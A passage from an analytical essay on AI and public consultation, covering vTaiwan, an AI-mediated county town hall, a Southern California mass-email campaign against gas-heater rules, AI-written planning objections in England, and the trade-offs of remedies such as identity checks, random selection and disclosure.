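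vTaiwan had no legal standing. It worked when a minister wanted to use it and civil servants brought it a problem they had not already solved. Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who had sponsored it, left office in 2016. Audrey Tang, a g0v member who had helped design vTaiwan, joined the government that year, but much of the official work on participation moved to Join, the state's own platform. There, a petition with 5,000 signatures obliges the ministry concerned to reply. vTaiwan's volunteers grew tired, the pandemic interrupted their meetings, and few major cases came to it after 2018.

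Narayanan gives a more favourable account, in which vTaiwan handled more than 28 issues between 2016 and 2024 and 80% of them led to government action. The 80% figure doesn't distinguish a new law from a smaller step, or show how closely the action followed what participants had agreed. Ministries also helped choose the issues, and they had little reason to submit one they didn't intend to act on.

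### Whether the public gained any power

On Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, the Bowling Green exercise sits on the consultation rung, because the county could ignore every one of the million votes. The pillar volunteers stood one rung higher, since they could advise, but officials had helped to recruit them. The published data does let anyone point out that traffic is missing from the strategic plan, but this is useful only if somebody has the time to look and an official has a reason to answer. In the National Association of Counties' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* (2026), Gorman said that most of those working on the plan would probably be out of county government by 2050.

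Taiwan's participants had more influence for a while. Their shared statements set the agenda for a public negotiation with the ministry and Uber, so officials could not quietly drop an awkward point. Arnstein's partnership rung requires citizens to hold a share of the decision that officials can't withdraw on their own, and vTaiwan never gave them that. Its influence faded when ministers turned to other channels, without anyone having to abolish it.

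A promise made before the vote would have changed this more than better software. Warren County could have promised to vote publicly on every idea that passed a set level of support in all clusters, and to give reasons for each refusal. The duty to reply on Join is a weaker form of this promise.

Lukensmeyer describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, gave up more control. The city had fought for years over a 165-acre stadium site, and its council asked 20 residents, chosen by lottery, to spend 30 hours on a proposal. They recommended a mix of uses. When an interest group gathered signatures to put its own single-use plan on the ballot, the council added the residents' proposal to the ballot, and voters chose the residents' proposal.

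## South Coast and England: when stakeholders use AI to write their comments

In Bowling Green, officials used AI to read residents' comments, but residents and lobbyists can also use AI to write comments. In 2025 a campaign in Southern California sent a regulator more than 20,000 emails opposing a clean-air proposal, through a platform that advertises its AI. Late that year, a company in England began selling AI-written objections to planning applications for £45.

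### The campaign against the heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent about two years preparing rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit the nitrogen oxides that form smog. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent 2,490 early deaths and bring $25.43 billion in health benefits over several decades, according to *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*, a statement from Earthjustice, a legal group that supported the rules.

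The gas utility SoCalGas, estate agents and chambers of commerce opposed the rules, and many residents worried about the cost of new equipment. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the Washington company CiviClick to turn this opposition into emails. The Los Angeles Times described the campaign in a February 2026 investigation, which also appeared in GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its own database.

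South Coast AQMD's log, *Comment letters to the board committee*, lists 9,331 opposing comments on 13 March 2025 and another 14,369 on 3 June. The dates fit Klink's account of two rounds of outreach, but the log does not include the sender's name. Supporters of the rules have built a website, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, where people can search for their own names. They attribute bulk comments there to CiviClick and a second firm, Swing Strategies. Supporters also sent letters in bulk, though their largest batch was 1,685.

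On 6 June the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules, and the older limits, last amended in 2004 and 2023, stayed in force (South Coast AQMD, *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*).

Staff had doubts about the emails. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, although a campaign platform might send genuine messages that way too. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about the comments sent in their names.

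In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. The next month, 22 state and local elected officials made a similar request, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported in March that nobody had opened a formal investigation. The board had sent the rules back to a committee and had not announced a date for another vote.

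### What nobody has established

The volume of emails, CiviClick's part in the campaign and the denials are well established, but the number of false comments isn't. Three of the five replies were denials, and five replies are too few for a precise estimate. Even if those five people were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the false share would run from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of 20,000 emails. They were not a random sample, because 167 other people never answered, and people who find their names on letters they didn't write may be more likely to reply than people who did write them.

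*Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article carried by QOSHE, reports that a Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people on the list and that all four denied sending anything. The Sierra Club had supported the rules, so an official check of a few hundred people would be more convincing, though it would need a much better response rate.

CiviClick denies sending emails without people's consent. Clevinger also denies that the firm used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI that asks people about an issue and tailors an email to their answers. If the firm really contacted half a million people, 20,000 emails would mean that about 4% responded, which is possible without forgery. Some of the people who deny sending emails may have clicked on a link and forgotten about it, but only the firm's records could show whether they clicked.

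Nobody has shown who paid. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, SoCalGas's parent company. But he also runs his own firm, and he did not answer the newspaper's questions about funding.

It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but in a sponsored magazine article about the campaign's success. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The rules would have won a majority if two of the seven opponents had switched sides, but the opponents had other reasons to vote no. Klink pointed out in an emailed statement that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, the district's log contains letters from dozens of cities, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, one of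 the seven, cited the cost to homeowners and small businesses in a statement from his office, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). The emails may have made that argument look more popular than it was, but board members could have found it persuasive without them.

The funding behind a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area is better documented, though gaps remain. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a software company that sent at least 85 letters to air regulators about gas water heaters. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who denied writing letters sent in their names. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. This payment came after the letters, since the Chronicle had reported the ten denials in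 March. Neither Chevron nor the council explained what the money was for.

State senator Christopher Cabaldon cited the South Coast campaign in support of a bill that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment, request records or speak at meetings under several California laws. It also bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person would. The ban covers only AI, so if Clevinger is right that CiviClick used none, the ban would not have applied to the South Coast emails even if thousands were forged.

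### Planning objections for £45

Local councils in England decide most planning applications. Officers assess them, and committees of councillors vote on many of the disputed ones. Both may consider only matters relevant to planning, such as traffic, design and local policy. They must therefore disregard a resident's complaint that a new block will lower the value of her house, but they can consider an objection based on the council's daylight policy.

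Hannah and Paul George, from Kent, created Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. The service scans an application for grounds to object and ranks them by likely impact. According to Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*, customers can pay £45 for a set of letters, reports, speeches and a video. Objector says it reduces errors by having two AI systems check each other's results.

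Another service, Planningobjection.com, asks for the application number and promises a letter within 24 hours. In sales text quoted in *War of the AI NIMBY bots (I am furious!)*, the service tells customers that more objections strengthen the case for refusal and urges them to share the site with their neighbours.

These services can make a dispute fairer. The planning lawyer Duck (2026) points out in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* that developers have long had consultants to argue in policy terms, while most residents had none. Far more people can afford £45 than a consultant's fee. On the shopping street, a disabled resident could use AI to turn "I can't get to the pharmacy" into an objection based on the council's own access policy. But the benefit goes mainly to people who already have a reason to write. A future tenant could use the same software to draft a letter of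 support, though she is unlikely to know about the application, as the Massachusetts hearings showed.

AI-written objections can also cite court cases and appeal decisions that do not exist, as Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) describes. An officer may need an hour to find out that a precedent is fake, and a councillor who trusts it may vote on the wrong grounds. Applicants use AI too, so their planning statements and financial reports carry the same risk.

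The other problem is volume. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign in 2025 produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester. If each one ran to 1,000 words, an officer reading 250 words a minute would need about 106 hours, or 14 working days, to read them. Duck cites a developer, Paul Smith of the Strategic Land Group, who says individual schemes can now attract thousands of long objections based on similar templates. These figures come from particular disputes, and Smith has an interest in discounting objections. Neither Peters nor Duck reports how these schemes were decided, so the counts do not show whether AI-written objections lead to more refusals.

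In principle, 1,588 copies of one argument should count no more than one copy. Smith himself says in Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* that the number and length of objections make no difference to how officers treat them. But councillors need votes, and Duck warns that a large number of objections can influence them even if the arguments are weak, and advises developers to prepare for this.

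### How councils and the government have responded

*Are we consulting with people*, from the RTPI, the planners' professional institute, explains that councils have a legal duty to consider every representation, so they cannot leave the letters unread.

The Planning Advisory Service, which helps English councils with planning, has tried to improve the letters before anyone sends them. PAS's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* are written partly for AI systems to read, and councils can add details of their local plans. They instruct an AI platform to:

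- admit when it cannot confirm a policy or case, and never invent one;
- separate the wording of a policy from its interpretation and from the user's opinion;
- keep an objection to an application to 800–1,000 words, unless the matter is complex;
- add a footer stating that AI helped to write the text;
- avoid encouraging bad-faith objections or automated mass submissions.

A resident who pastes these instructions into a chatbot will probably get a shorter and more accurate letter. But the guidelines are only advice, and a service that profits from each letter it sells has little reason to follow the last one. The guidelines also do little about a campaign in which 1,588 people each send a polite, accurate letter of 900 words.

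The government is also giving officers AI to deal with the letters. One tool, Consult, finds themes in consultation responses. Another, which Cambridge's planners tried, sorts comments. The housing ministry has paid £45,000 to test the comment-sorting tool with five more authorities, including Hull and Milton Keynes (MHCLG, *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential*, 2026). It has also supported a further pilot to free officers for "meaningful judgement" (MHCLG, *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis*, 2026).

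English councils are also due to try an AI tool that Google built to help process planning applications. The government presented it as a way to speed up housebuilding, while Duck notes that the Financial Times described it as an answer to AI-written objections. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) likewise describes a prototype intended to help officers process applications faster.

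Such tools should handle the volume well, because software can easily group 1,588 similar letters. But as in Bowling Green, a summary can omit a point that few people raise, such as a flooding culvert mentioned by one sender who added a sentence to the template. Officers could ask the tool to show what each letter adds to the template, and read those additions themselves.

### What effort used to show

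Even before reading a comment, officials could once assume that its writer had found out about the proposal, understood enough of it to respond, and given up part of an evening to do so. Cabaldon calls this effort "friction" in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, and asks how a mayor can know what matters to the public once AI has removed it.

Suppose a new block would affect 400 households. Twenty would lose their daylight, and each would pay £300 to stop the scheme. The other 380 mildly dislike it and would each pay £10. A household writes a comment if stopping the scheme is worth more to it than the time and effort of writing.

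| | Writing takes an evening, worth £50 | AI cuts the cost to £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Households that write | 20 | 400 |
| Share of letters from households that lose daylight | 100% | 5% |
| What stopping the scheme is worth to all the writers | £6,000 | £9,800 |
| What councillors infer if they value every letter at £50 or more | at least £1,000 | at least £20,000 |

With AI, the councillors hear from everyone who dislikes the scheme, which is useful. But if they still treat each letter as a sign of strong feeling, they will overestimate the opposition by a factor of two and may overlook the 20 households with the most to lose.

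The least realistic part of the example is its assumption that everyone can spare an evening equally easily. A carer who would lose her daylight may have no evening to spare, while a retired neighbour with a mild objection may enjoy writing letters. The effort people put into comments therefore reflected their free time, education and confidence as well as how much they cared, and AI also reduces that bias. Requiring the old effort again would exclude people who lack that time, education or confidence.

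A paid campaign distorts the signal further because the sponsor supplies much of the effort, so the number of emails depends partly on the sponsor's budget and mailing list. Real senders have at least agreed to click, while a forged comment doesn't show that the named person agreed to anything.

Fake and mass-produced comments predate AI. In 2017, about 18 million of the 22 million comments that a US regulator received on internet rules were fake, and many of them used real people's names. However, officials could often recognise a form letter by its repeated wording and treat it as a petition. AI can word every letter differently, so that a single campaign looks like thousands of people writing independently.

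### Whom each remedy would shut out

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent | Who could lose a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | comments in other people's names | real people sending ready-made letters | people who fear giving their names or lack documents |
| Ignoring volume | gains from sending more copies | invented law in a single letter | large groups with one simple objection |
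| Random selection | campaigns filling the room with supporters | lobbying of the officials who decide | the few people whom a scheme affects most |
| Disclosure of AI use | honest users hiding how they wrote | lies about it | people whose letters officials then discount |

**Identity checks** address the worst complaint from South Coast, that people found their names on letters they had not written. The district is considering human verification for every comment. A confirmation email would be cheap, but it could exclude genuine comments. In the district's own check, people confirmed two out of 172 comments, and accepting only those would have discarded any others that were genuine. A link that arrives within seconds of sending should get more replies than a query long afterwards, but some real people would still miss it.

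Stricter checks exclude more people, such as a tenant who doesn't want her landlord to know that she has objected to his extension. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy opposed the bill partly because Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias, and officials might have to invade their privacy to decide who is human. Asking only for a postcode, as some engagement specialists suggest, protects privacy better, but a forger with a mailing list could easily supply one.

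**Ignoring volume** needs no new technology, and English officers are already supposed to do it. It would remove most of the incentive for mass campaigns. It suits questions of fact, such as whether a culvert floods, because one good letter can settle them. It works less well when a decision depends on how many people would bear a cost. If 10,000 households could not afford a new heater, a regulator that treated their letters as one argument would miss how widespread the problem was. A random survey would measure that better than counting letters.

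**Random selection** prevents campaigners from choosing the participants. Fort Collins used a lottery to choose the 20 residents who drew up a plan for its stadium site, so no sponsor could have bought a seat. But a lottery can easily miss the people a scheme affects most. If a town of 50,000 picks 100 people at random and ten residents live beside the site, there is about a 98% chance that none of the ten will be picked. A lottery also omits future residents who live elsewhere. The town would have to invite both groups separately, and someone would have to decide who belongs in each.

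The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, already expects parties to take responsibility for what they submit and to **disclose** certain uses of AI (*Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*). Iain Gilbey of Pinsent Masons wants councils to accept objections only if they come with a declaration. A declaration could help an officer decide which citations to check first. But it would do little to stop a forger, who could lie, and it could count against someone who used AI because of dyslexia or poor English. Some US agencies are considering software to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg. That would penalise the same people even if they had been honest about using AI.

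Councils are also considering whether to set word limits and to ask people to explain their complaints aloud. A spoken explanation would bring back some of the effort of complaining, and an officer could ask questions. It would also once again favour people who speak confidently and are free during office hours, unless councils offered evening calls, interpreters and a written alternative.

A disclosure rule for mass campaigns would be more useful if it covered payment instead of AI use. Anyone who organised more than, say, 100 comments would have to disclose the client, the amount paid and the text people saw before they agreed to send it. An unpaid residents' group could comply in a few minutes. Under this rule, the South Coast board would have known before the vote who had paid for the emails, whether or not AI had written them. In the Bay Area, Green was able to report Chevron's payment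 because it appeared in lobbying disclosures.
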